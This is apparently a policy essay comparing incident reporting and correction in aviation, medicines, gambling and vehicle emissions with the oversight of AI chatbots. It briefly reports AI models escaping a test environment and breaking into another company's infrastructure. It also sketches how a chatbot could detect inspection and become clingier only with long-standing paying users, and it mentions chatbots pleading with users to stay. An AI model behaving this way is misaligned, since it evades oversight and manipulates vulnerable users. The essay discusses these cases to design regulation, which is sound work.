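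ASRS cannot order repairs and does not investigate crashes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975 and can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises airlines. Nobody can use the Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so its investigators can concentrate on causes and leave liability to the courts.

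The Board can only make recommendations, but the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. The directive sets out what owners must inspect, repair or replace, and by when. Nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply. In an emergency the FAA can issue a directive within days or ground a whole fleet.

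### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. False readings from a sensor had caused a new flight-control program, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manual.

Commercial pressure had influenced the design for years. Boeing was competing with a more fuel-efficient Airbus and wanted to sell the MAX as one that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required such training. Kroll and colleagues recount that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities concerning MCAS. The company argued that MCAS's record on a military tanker was enough evidence, although the MAX version worked differently.

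The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. A congressional inquiry in 2020 found several cases in which these employees knew of a safety concern and did not report it to the FAA. Their conflict of interest was even more direct than that of an auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract.

The first correction came soon after the crash, on 7 November, when the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the aircraft kept forcing its nose down. It did not mention MCAS, and the fleet stayed in service while Boeing rewrote the software. That month one captain complained to ASRS that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

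A second MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, 135 days after the first crash, and then kept it grounded for 20 months.

After a crash, the FAA had an alarming forecast and the authority to ground the fleet, but it chose a weaker response and trusted pilots to cope until the software was ready. The earlier design decisions fit Rasmussen's account of drift towards a safety boundary.

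### From a side effect to a warning

Drug regulators do more of their work before release. A manufacturer usually has to test a new medicine in three stages of human trials and show that its benefits outweigh its known risks. But the trials often include only a few thousand people. If a drug causes a reaction in 1 patient in 10,000, the chance of even one case among 3,000 people who take it in a trial is 26%. Many trials also leave out frail patients and those who take several other medicines.

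Regulators therefore keep looking for side effects after approval, a practice known as pharmacovigilance. Doctors, pharmacists and patients send in spontaneous reports of suspected reactions. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. In the United States, manufacturers must pass on reports of serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days. Regulators in many countries use the same electronic format and the same dictionary of medical terms, so they can count cases from different hospitals together.

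Regulators never hear about most adverse drug reactions. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, which means that about 1 reaction in 17 was reported.

Even so, a large collection of reports can show that a drug and a reaction appear together unusually often. The invented figures below concern a painkiller and heart attacks.

| | Reports of a heart attack | Reports of other reactions |
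|---|---|---|
| The painkiller | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 98,000 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds that a report concerns a heart attack in the two rows:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (40/960) / (2,000/98,000) ≈ 2.04

Chance could produce some of this difference, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)] ≈ 1.48 to 2.81

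A common rule flags a drug for review if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three cases. This painkiller meets both conditions.

The result does not mean that the painkiller doubles the risk of a heart attack. The table contains only reports, so readers cannot tell from it how many people took the drug safely. People who need painkillers may also be older than the average patient and have more heart attacks anyway.

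If doctors under-reported every drug and reaction equally, all four numbers would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay the same, but they don't. If a newspaper links the painkiller to heart attacks and doctors send in 40 more cases that they would otherwise have ignored, the ROR rises to 4.08, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. If the drug instead becomes notorious for a rash, which brings in 1,000 extra reports, the original 40 heart attack reports remain, but the ROR falls to exactly 1 and the signal disappears.

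A signal is therefore a reason to investigate. Assessors read the individual cases, look for a plausible biological mechanism and compare users with non-users in medical records. If the evidence holds up, the regulator can change the label, add a prominent warning, restrict who may take the drug or remove it from the market.

### Vioxx

The American company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 and promoted it as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. By March 2000 Merck had results from a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, in which those taking Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out.

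The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not get information about Vioxx's heart risk onto the drug's label until April 2002. At the time, it had to negotiate such wording with the manufacturer, Merck. It could not order safety changes to a label until Congress gave it that power in 2007. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking the drug as among those taking a placebo.

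Four and a half years had passed since the first clear signal. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the available trials in 2004 and concluded that the evidence had been strong enough by the end of 2000. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. By 2003 the drug was bringing Merck about $2.5 billion a year, so the company gained a great deal from each year that the risk remained uncertain.

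Spontaneous reports are poor at revealing that a drug makes an already common condition more likely. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a doctor who treats one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Researchers needed comparison groups to find the added risk. The same problem would arise with chatbots, because loneliness and lost sleep are common among people who have never used one.

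### Which conditions hold for AI products

| Condition | Aviation | Medicines | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can recognise the event | Yes, for crashes and near misses | Often, unless the illness is common anyway | Yes for a suicide or an acute crisis, rarely for growing dependence |
| Experts agree on what counts as a case | Yes | Mostly, through a shared dictionary | Not for dependence |
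| Reporters use a common form | Yes, within each system | Yes, in many countries | Only in parts, mainly in the EU |
| The product stays the same | For years | For decades | Often for only weeks |
| Someone knows how many people use it | Yes | Roughly, from sales and prescriptions | Yes, but usually only the provider |
| An authority can stop sales | Yes | Yes | In the EU, for breaches of the AI Act; American powers are less direct |

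Slow harm is harder to trace when a product is updated often. If a product changes every week, someone who becomes dependent on it over 20 weeks has used 20 versions, and no one can tell from a report which of them was responsible. A delay as long as the one over Vioxx would span more than 200 weekly versions. Reports about chatbots should therefore record the dates of use and, where the product displays it, the version.

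Regulators might define a case of chatbot dependence as a person who has tried at least twice in three months to cut down on using a chatbot, failed both times, and given up a regular activity or relationship because of it. This definition would miss some people and include others whose problems have another cause, but drug reports have the same faults and are still useful. It would at least let countries compare their figures.

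In other respects a chatbot is easier to monitor than a drug. The provider knows how many people used each version and can keep the conversations, so it could calculate rates of harm, whereas a drug regulator has only ratios between reports. Months after an A/B test, the provider can also ask both groups about their sleep and friendships. A drug company has to recruit volunteers and run a costly trial to make the same comparison.

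AI products can also be recalled faster than aircraft or medicines, because no mechanic or pharmacist has to act. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. However, withdrawing an AI companion can hurt the people who rely on it. When Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users described something like grief. Doctors reduce the dose of some medicines gradually because stopping suddenly can cause harm, and an order to change a companion could similarly allow time for a gradual change unless the danger is immediate.

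### What AI incident databases collect

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares the best-known public records of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database groups public reports about the same event into one record, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts those records by cause and type of harm. The OECD runs a monitor that clusters news stories and also includes hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. The editors of AIAAIC select incidents and controversies by hand.

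*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, mostly in outline. They also use different definitions and reporting methods, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), so adding up their totals would mean little. They will miss a man who quietly stops seeing his friends, because no journalist writes about it, though a teenager's suicide that leads to a lawsuit will probably appear.

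Collecting more records would not by itself make products safer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent and the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an open question. Researchers have begun to use language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, but a model cannot recover a reward signal or an A/B test result that the report omits, so someone inside the company has to disclose it.

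*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate AI incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation does.

I would be a mistake to copy the protection without asking who receives it.

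ASRS protects individuals who made an honest mistake but excludes deliberate violations. An engineer who reports that an update has made users more dependent deserves similar protection, but not a provider that knowingly kept the update because it raised revenue.

### The AI Act's serious-incident duty

Compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted it by July 2025. California has since required developers of the most advanced models to report critical incidents.

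The EU's main rule for AI systems is the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
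- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. Under these limits, an official response should come at most 22 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, compared with the 135 days the FAA took to ground the 737 MAX.

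The duty applies to few systems so far. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Even then, the provider of a companion app outside the high-risk category will not have to report incidents under Article 73. The Commission missed its August 2025 deadline for guidance and published a draft with a reporting form that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

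Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how to meet it. Companies that sign the code agree to report a death within 10 days, and serious harm to mental or physical health within 15, if their model was involved or they reasonably suspect it was. They must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and include relevant patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. They then update the authorities at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. A psychiatric crisis after months of conversation with a chatbot could fall under these rules.

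The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office's best-known case is a security incident. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that similar incidents may not be reportable in future. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

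*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending Article 73 to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. Article 73 would then also cover companion apps and lesser harms. But every deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident, and a provider that never asks its users about dependence may never become aware of it. To catch harm that develops slowly, the law would also have to require providers to look for it, for example by regularly surveying a random sample of users and reporting the results even when nobody has complained.

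## Gambling and vehicle emissions: profitable harm and gamed tests

Online gambling operators in Britain already have to look for customers who are coming to harm, even if nobody complains. Their records of every bet help them do this, but these customers are often the ones who bring in the most money. Carmakers sold diesel cars for years that passed the official pollution test but far exceeded the limit on ordinary roads. The provider of a companion chatbot could likewise make the most money from users who are coming to harm, and its chatbot could pass safety tests but behave worse in ordinary use.

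### Who gambling operators earn from

Landman Economics estimated for a House of Lords committee that people with gambling problems generated 20% of online gambling profits in Britain, and people at moderate risk another 17%. *The demographic sources of Ontario gambling revenue*, the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling's summary of an older Canadian study, reports that people with moderate or severe problems supplied 35% of all gambling revenue and 60% of the revenue from machines.

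Some estimates are much higher. Vixio, a news service on gambling regulation, describes a British study in which a third of online casino players were at moderate risk or worse, and this group accounted for about 90% of the spending. The study relied on self-reported spending, which gamblers often misremember.

Company records are more accurate about money, but they don't include survey answers about harm. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analysed a year of transactions by about 140,000 British gamblers and confirmed that operators depend heavily on relatively few customers. Some big spenders are simply rich, however, so measuring the share of revenue that comes from problem gamblers would require asking a sample of customers about gambling problems and matching the answers to their accounts, which operators could do.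 In 2022 the regulator, the Gambling Commission, had no such figure for casinos, according to its response to a public request, *Casino revenue from problem gamblers*.

### What British operators must do

Behavioural markers of harm are patterns of account activity that often accompany gambling problems. Typical markers are raising bets after a loss, depositing again within minutes, playing through the night, and lifting a deposit limit that the customer set earlier. No single marker proves a problem, but several together justify a closer look. Operators must watch for these signs and act on them, for example by sending a message, stopping bonus offers, imposing a deposit limit or closing the account. The Gambling Commission has strengthened this duty considerably.

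Operators must also check public records, such as bankruptcy records, once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in a month. The Commission has piloted a fuller assessment of financial risk for the highest spenders. In July 2026, it decided to introduce this assessment in stages (Dawson, 2026, *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*).

Customers can block themselves from every licensed gambling site for six months, a year or five years by signing up once with GAMSTOP, a national self-exclusion register. About 47% of exclusions are for five years, according to Track360's *Responsible Gambling Statistics 2026* (2026), so many people evidently want a barrier they can't easily remove.

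The Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance* limits every player to £5 per spin on online slots from April 2025, and 18- to 24-year-olds to £2 from May 2025. The government set the lower limit because evidence linked that age group to more harm. The £5 limit is still loose, because slots may spin every 2.5 seconds. At that rate a player can stake £7,200 an hour, and a game that keeps 5% of stakes would take £360 of it on average.

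### What happened after the rules changed

In 2021, Britain limited the speed of online slot games and banned features such as autoplay. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) found that people played less intensely afterwards and did not raise their stakes to make up for slower spins. Its data included 35.6 billion spins from the six months before the changes. Stakes, speeds and session lengths all fell, yet slot revenue kept rising, so people must have played more in total or faced worse odds. The assessment measured play, and less intense play does not necessarily mean fewer people have gambling problems.

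The stake limits produced a similar pattern. Online casino yield, the money operators keep after paying out winnings, grew by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025/26, according to Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*. AlienWP's *UK online gambling yield rises 7% to £1.55 billion in Q1 2026* repeats official figures that compare the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier:

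| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Yield from slots | Up 12%, to £773 million |
| All sessions | Up 18%, to 202 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | Down 12% |

Long sessions therefore fell by about a quarter as a share of the total. That is encouraging, but comparing two years can't separate the effect of the limits from the effects of other changes. Rising revenue doesn't prove that the limits failed either, because the few people who used to bet £20 a spin may now be losing less. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings of a formal evaluation by the end of 2026.

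The industry's main objection is that strict rules drive the heaviest gamblers to illegal sites, which offer no protection. Forrest and McHale take this seriously, warning of "an existential threat to regulated operators" if high spenders leave or hard limits cut off much of their revenue (quoted in Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*, 2024). The regulator found no sizeable shift to other gambling products after the 2021 changes, but its market data come from licensed businesses, so they would not show a move to illegal ones. Growth in licensed casino revenue is evidence against a mass exodus, but a few thousand people with severe problems, who matter most here, could still have left. The objection is a better reason to pursue illegal sites than to leave legal products as they are.

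Since April 2025 operators have also paid a compulsory levy, set at 1.1% of yield for online businesses. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Before other taxes, an operator still keeps almost 99p of each extra pound it wins, so the levy barely changes the incentive to keep people playing. Its value is that it takes control of the funding away from the industry. Charities and researchers used to depend on the industry's voluntary donations, and GambleAware, which distributed much of this money, was criticised for that dependence, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre*.

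### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

The main American emissions test is public and exact. A car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a set pattern of speeds for 1,877 seconds, covering the equivalent of 11.04 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, examined Volkswagen's engine software and reconstructed how it detected such tests:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all were within set ranges, the car began in test mode, with its pollution controls fully on.
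2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance covered and the time elapsed with stored curves, several of which closely followed official tests.
3. Once the car had strayed from every stored curve, the software switched to road settings and weakened the controls.

Some versions of the software released in December 2014 also checked whether the steering wheel was being turned, because a car tested on rollers doesn't turn corners. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen by then.

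The design was cautious. If a real journey resembled a test, the car ran clean for longer, with little downside for Volkswagen. Simpler methods also work. In the early 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more with the air conditioning on, which official tests missed because they ran with it off. Contag and colleagues also found a Fiat that used a timer, since emissions tests are short.

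### How a road test exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hoped to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), an emissions research centre at West Virginia University. It awarded the centre about $69,000 to test cars on American roads, and those tests uncovered the gap.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. In the laboratory, the two Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car mostly stayed within the limit but emitted about ten times as much in the hills.

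The team finished testing in May 2013 and reported a year later. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, and its engineers admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015. American regulators formally accused the company 15 days later, more than two years after the road tests. Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide.

Other manufacturers' cars also had large gaps between laboratory and road emissions. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reports that when several European governments retested diesels, almost all the recent models exceeded the limit on the road, sometimes more than tenfold. Carmakers also created gaps without defeat devices by using slack in the old laboratory rules, for example on tyre pressure and vehicle weight. Between 2001 and 2016, official carbon dioxide figures for new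 European cars fell by almost 31%, while estimated emissions on the road fell by only 9%. Goodhart's law predicts this result when improving a test score costs a company less than improving its product.

### What Europe changed

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads in real traffic, as well as a better laboratory test. Portable instruments are less precise, so the rules allow a margin over the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre for diesels. Regulators have tightened it in steps:

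| Standard | Multiple of the laboratory limit allowed on the road | Road limit for diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Euro 6d | 1.43 | 114.4 mg/km |
| Euro 6e (from September 2023) | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The road tests worked. The EU's Joint Research Centre retested about 90 cars that manufacturers had certified under the new rules, and every one met its road limit, according to its *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). Many older diesels had emitted several grams per kilometre. The retests followed the official road procedure, so a carmaker could in theory have tuned its cars to pass. Roadside sensors are a more independent check because they measure passing traffic. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) reports that, in sensor data from 2013 to 2023, new diesels became almost as clean as petrol cars.

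Road tests still exclude aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, and the Court of Auditors warns that carmakers may optimise for the conditions the tests cover. Regulators have therefore added surprise tests and checks on cars already in use. Since 2016 manufacturers have also had to declare every condition under which a car changes its pollution controls. If a regulator later finds an undeclared condition, the omission is itself a breach, so nobody has to prove what the engineers intended.

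### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

Pollution can be measured in standard units, and nobody wants more of it. Gambling operators can count losses exactly, but losing £500 a month may be trivial for one customer and ruinous for another, so Britain checks people's finances as well as their bets. Chatbot use is harder still to judge. Someone might spend a long evening with a chatbot to practise for a job interview or to avoid applying for jobs, and there is no agreed unit for distinguishing the two.

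A gambling operator's income is its customers' losses. A chatbot provider that charges a flat monthly fee loses money on very long sessions, so it may not depend on its heaviest users as a casino does. An app that sells extra messages or virtual gifts is much closer to the casino's model. A regulator would need a provider's accounts to know which kind of business it runs.

For these reasons, a universal cap on daily messages would be a poor equivalent of the £5 stake limit. The 2021 slot rules are a better model because they removed features that sped up play but left people free to continue. A chatbot provider could likewise remove pleas for users to stay without limiting anyone's conversation.

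### What could transfer

The monitoring duties placed on gambling operators could extend to chatbot providers, since they hold the records that might reveal trouble. Possible markers include regular use at 3 a.m., reinstalling an app soon after deleting it, and telling the chatbot about wanting to stop. Researchers would first have to test these markers by surveying consenting users about dependence and comparing their answers with their account records. The law would also have to limit how much conversation providers may read for this purpose. Even good markers will flag many contented users, so the first response should be mild, such as offering a summary of recent use. Providers should also report how much of their revenue comes from their heaviest 5% of users, so that the regulator need not rely on outside estimates.

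A self-exclusion register would suit companion apps, but only if the apps could reliably identify people who had joined the register. Displacement would be a problem here as well, because someone shut out of every app could run a freely available model on their own computer.

The clearest lesson from the emissions scandal is to test products unannounced and in real use. A provider could copy Volkswagen's cautious design by having its chatbot treat every new account as a possible test and become clingier only after a month of regular use and a few payments. Inspectors would need old accounts with believable histories, and legal protection from terms of service that forbid such accounts. They would also need a numerical limit, with a margin for the variation in ordinary conversation. This margin would shrink as testing methods improve. The duty to declare would be easier to adopt. It would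 require a provider to list every circumstance in which its product treats users differently, including the age of the account and any sign of automation, and failing to declare one would be a breach.

Independent research needs a dependable source of money that the companies do not control. A levy on AI providers could supply it, provided that a public body chose the projects. Britain has a levy for gambling research, but Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* reports one critic's worry that the funding rules still allow partners backed by gambling money. Funding alone would also achieve less here than it did in West Virginia, where Thompson and colleagues could put their instruments in an ordinary car, because nobody outside a chatbot company can rerun its A/B tests. A research levy would therefore have to come with a legal right to the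 company's data.

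## Checking whether a correction worked, and who corrects the overseers

After Britain limited stakes on online slots, long sessions fell and revenue rose, but nobody could tell how much of either change the limits had caused. Any correction to a chatbot will raise the same problem, because use also changes with the school year, the news and each new model. To measure a correction's effect, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it.

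### Ways to estimate what a rule did

Suppose that one American state bans chatbots from pleading with users to stay and its neighbour does not. In surveys, the share of companion-app users who have tried and failed to cut down falls from 12% to 9% in the state with the ban, and from 11% to 10% next door. A plain before-and-after comparison would credit the ban with a fall of 3 points. The method known as difference-in-differences subtracts the change that happened anyway:

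effect = (9 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −2 points

This is right only if both states would otherwise have followed the same trend. An evaluator can partly check that by comparing the two states over several earlier years.

If many states adopt the same law on different dates, each state can serve as a comparison until its own law starts. A scandal or new model that arrives in a single month cannot easily explain falls that follow each state's own starting date. The comparison should use only states where the law has not yet started, because if a law's benefits grow over time, comparing late adopters with early ones can make a helpful law look useless.

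Providers can undermine both designs by changing the product everywhere at once, which is often cheaper than running a separate version for each state. People in neighboring states then get the same protection, so the law seems to have had no effect.

A randomised test avoids this problem. The provider gives the corrected version to a random group of users and keeps the old version for the rest, as in an ordinary A/B test. The regulator's supervision makes the result credible: it fixes the outcomes, the length of the test and the analysis in advance, and keeps its own copy of the raw data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failed attempts to cut down from 5% of users to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

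7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700 people

who answer the survey. A large provider could find them in a day, whereas most academic teams never could. Keeping the old version for some users also withholds a protection from them, so the regulator should end the test once the answer is clear.

| Design | Data it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with a comparison group | The same measure for both groups, over several periods before and after the rule | The groups were already moving apart |
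| Staggered introduction | The same, for many places, with exact starting dates | Providers change the product everywhere at once |
| Supervised randomised test | The list of who got which version, usage records and follow-up surveys | The test ends before slow harm appears, or the provider chooses the outcomes |

Researchers can sometimes run randomised trials without the company's help. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said they had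 started asking friends and colleagues for help instead. A rule aimed only at clingy AI companions would not address productivity use that replaces contact with other people.

The experiment also suggests that survey answers about AI use may be unreliable. Two weeks after it ended, members of the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the others did, but the usage records that 326 participants chose to share showed no significant difference.

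### Playtime limits in China and South Korea

In November 2019 China limited under-18s to an hour and a half of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing overnight. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined 7 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion Chinese gamer profiles, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after it. The data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week.

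After China limited playing time, the share of profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. Belgium, Poland, Russia and several other countries without the rule saw larger rises over the same weeks, so the limit probably did not increase heavy play, but there was no sign of a fall. When China tightened the limit in 2021 to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays, heavy play again rose slightly.

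Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Children could borrow an adult's account, and the Unity data mostly cover small developers, which may not have checked ages. Heavy players may also have moved to these small games from the large, compliant ones.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because the records do not include ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in the Unity data, and all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%. Ordinary changes in how much adults play would have hidden that drop. The study does show that the rule did not reduce heavy play overall in this part of the market, but evaluating a rule for children requires data that identify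 which players are children.

A smaller study reached the opposite conclusion. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 459 rural Chinese adolescents three times over the year after the 2021 rules. Among those who scored as addicted at the start, reported play fell from 3.5 hours a week to 2.6. But the first survey began in the month the rules took effect, so the study had no data from before them, and it had no unaffected group for comparison. People chosen for an unusually high score also tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between. The paper cites evidence that minors turn to short videos when they cannot play games, and that shift would look like a success in a study that measured only gaming.

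South Korea offers a cleaner comparison. From November 2011 it barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., so 16-year-olds could serve as a control group. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho et al., 2018) compared the age groups in national surveys of about 244,000 adolescents. The table shows how the younger group's daily internet use changed relative to the older group's.

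| Year | Change in daily internet use | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −3.6 minutes | Yes |
| 2013 | −3.2 minutes | Yes |
| 2014 | −1.1 minutes | No |
| 2015 | +2.2 minutes | No |

The ban had no detectable effect on internet addiction or sleep. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, used only the first two years of the same survey and found that the ban increased sleep by 1.5 minutes and reduced the probability of addiction by 0.7 percentage points. They also found that it made young people slightly more likely to be among the heaviest internet users. Evaluators would have seen a small success after one year and, if they had continued for four, would have seen it fade.

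The surveys measured all internet use, so they could have missed a change in gaming alone. However, *A Study on the effect of the policy of online game shutdown*, a Korean analysis, looked at young people's gaming hours directly and found no effect from either the night-time ban or a separate scheme that restricted play selectively. The ban mostly left out mobile games, which were spreading quickly in those years, so young people may have switched to playing on their phones.

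### Do reminders work?

Prompts can help people stop when they want to. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a laboratory test with 59 students in which 90% of those who saw a pop-up kept to the spending limit they had set, compared with 43% of those who did not. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* (Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) tested full-screen prompts that appeared when people passed their own limits on social media. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that people who received the prompts spent less time on the apps they considered most problematic. But the prompts did not significantly improve wellbeing, mood or stress compared with the control group. The trial had only 70 participants, a quarter of whom dropped out before the final survey, and one of the researchers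 worked for the company that makes the prompting app.

These people had volunteered and chosen their own limits, whereas a reminder required by law interrupts everyone. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine*, a review of many such tools, found that reminders helped reduce screen overuse but sometimes annoyed people, and that users could come to ignore vibrations and similar signals. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) studied chatbots for people with cognitive impairments. Caregivers valued conversation limits and interruptions, but users did not always welcome them, particularly when no person was as easy to reach as the chatbot.

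Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper from February 2026 that reminding people a chatbot is not human could strengthen the attachment the reminder is meant to weaken. Such reminders assume that people become attached because they forget what they are talking to. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, the two researchers point to several studies in which people knew what their companion was and became strongly attached anyway. Many people confide in a chatbot precisely because it is not human and so cannot judge them or gossip, and confiding increases closeness. A reminder could also hurt isolated people by telling them that their one source of support is not a person, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

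Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis about harm on isolated users. Part of the chain has some support, since *How AI Companionship Develops* links confiding in a companion to greater dependence. There is also good evidence that most people know they are talking to an AI without the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. At least 98% knew they had talked to an AI, even in the group that saw no label.

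| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label and banner identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The experiment measured persuasion in one short conversation, so it does not show how a label affects dependence. It does suggest testing a better reminder, such as "This app earns more when you stay," which discloses a commercial incentive that "I am an AI" does not. The reminder's effect might wear off with repetition.

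Labels can matter when people would otherwise be deceived. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 participants. In deep conversations, an AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only if participants believed it was human. This supports telling people once, clearly, at the start that they are talking to an AI, but it gives little evidence about repeating the message every three hours to someone who chose an AI companion.

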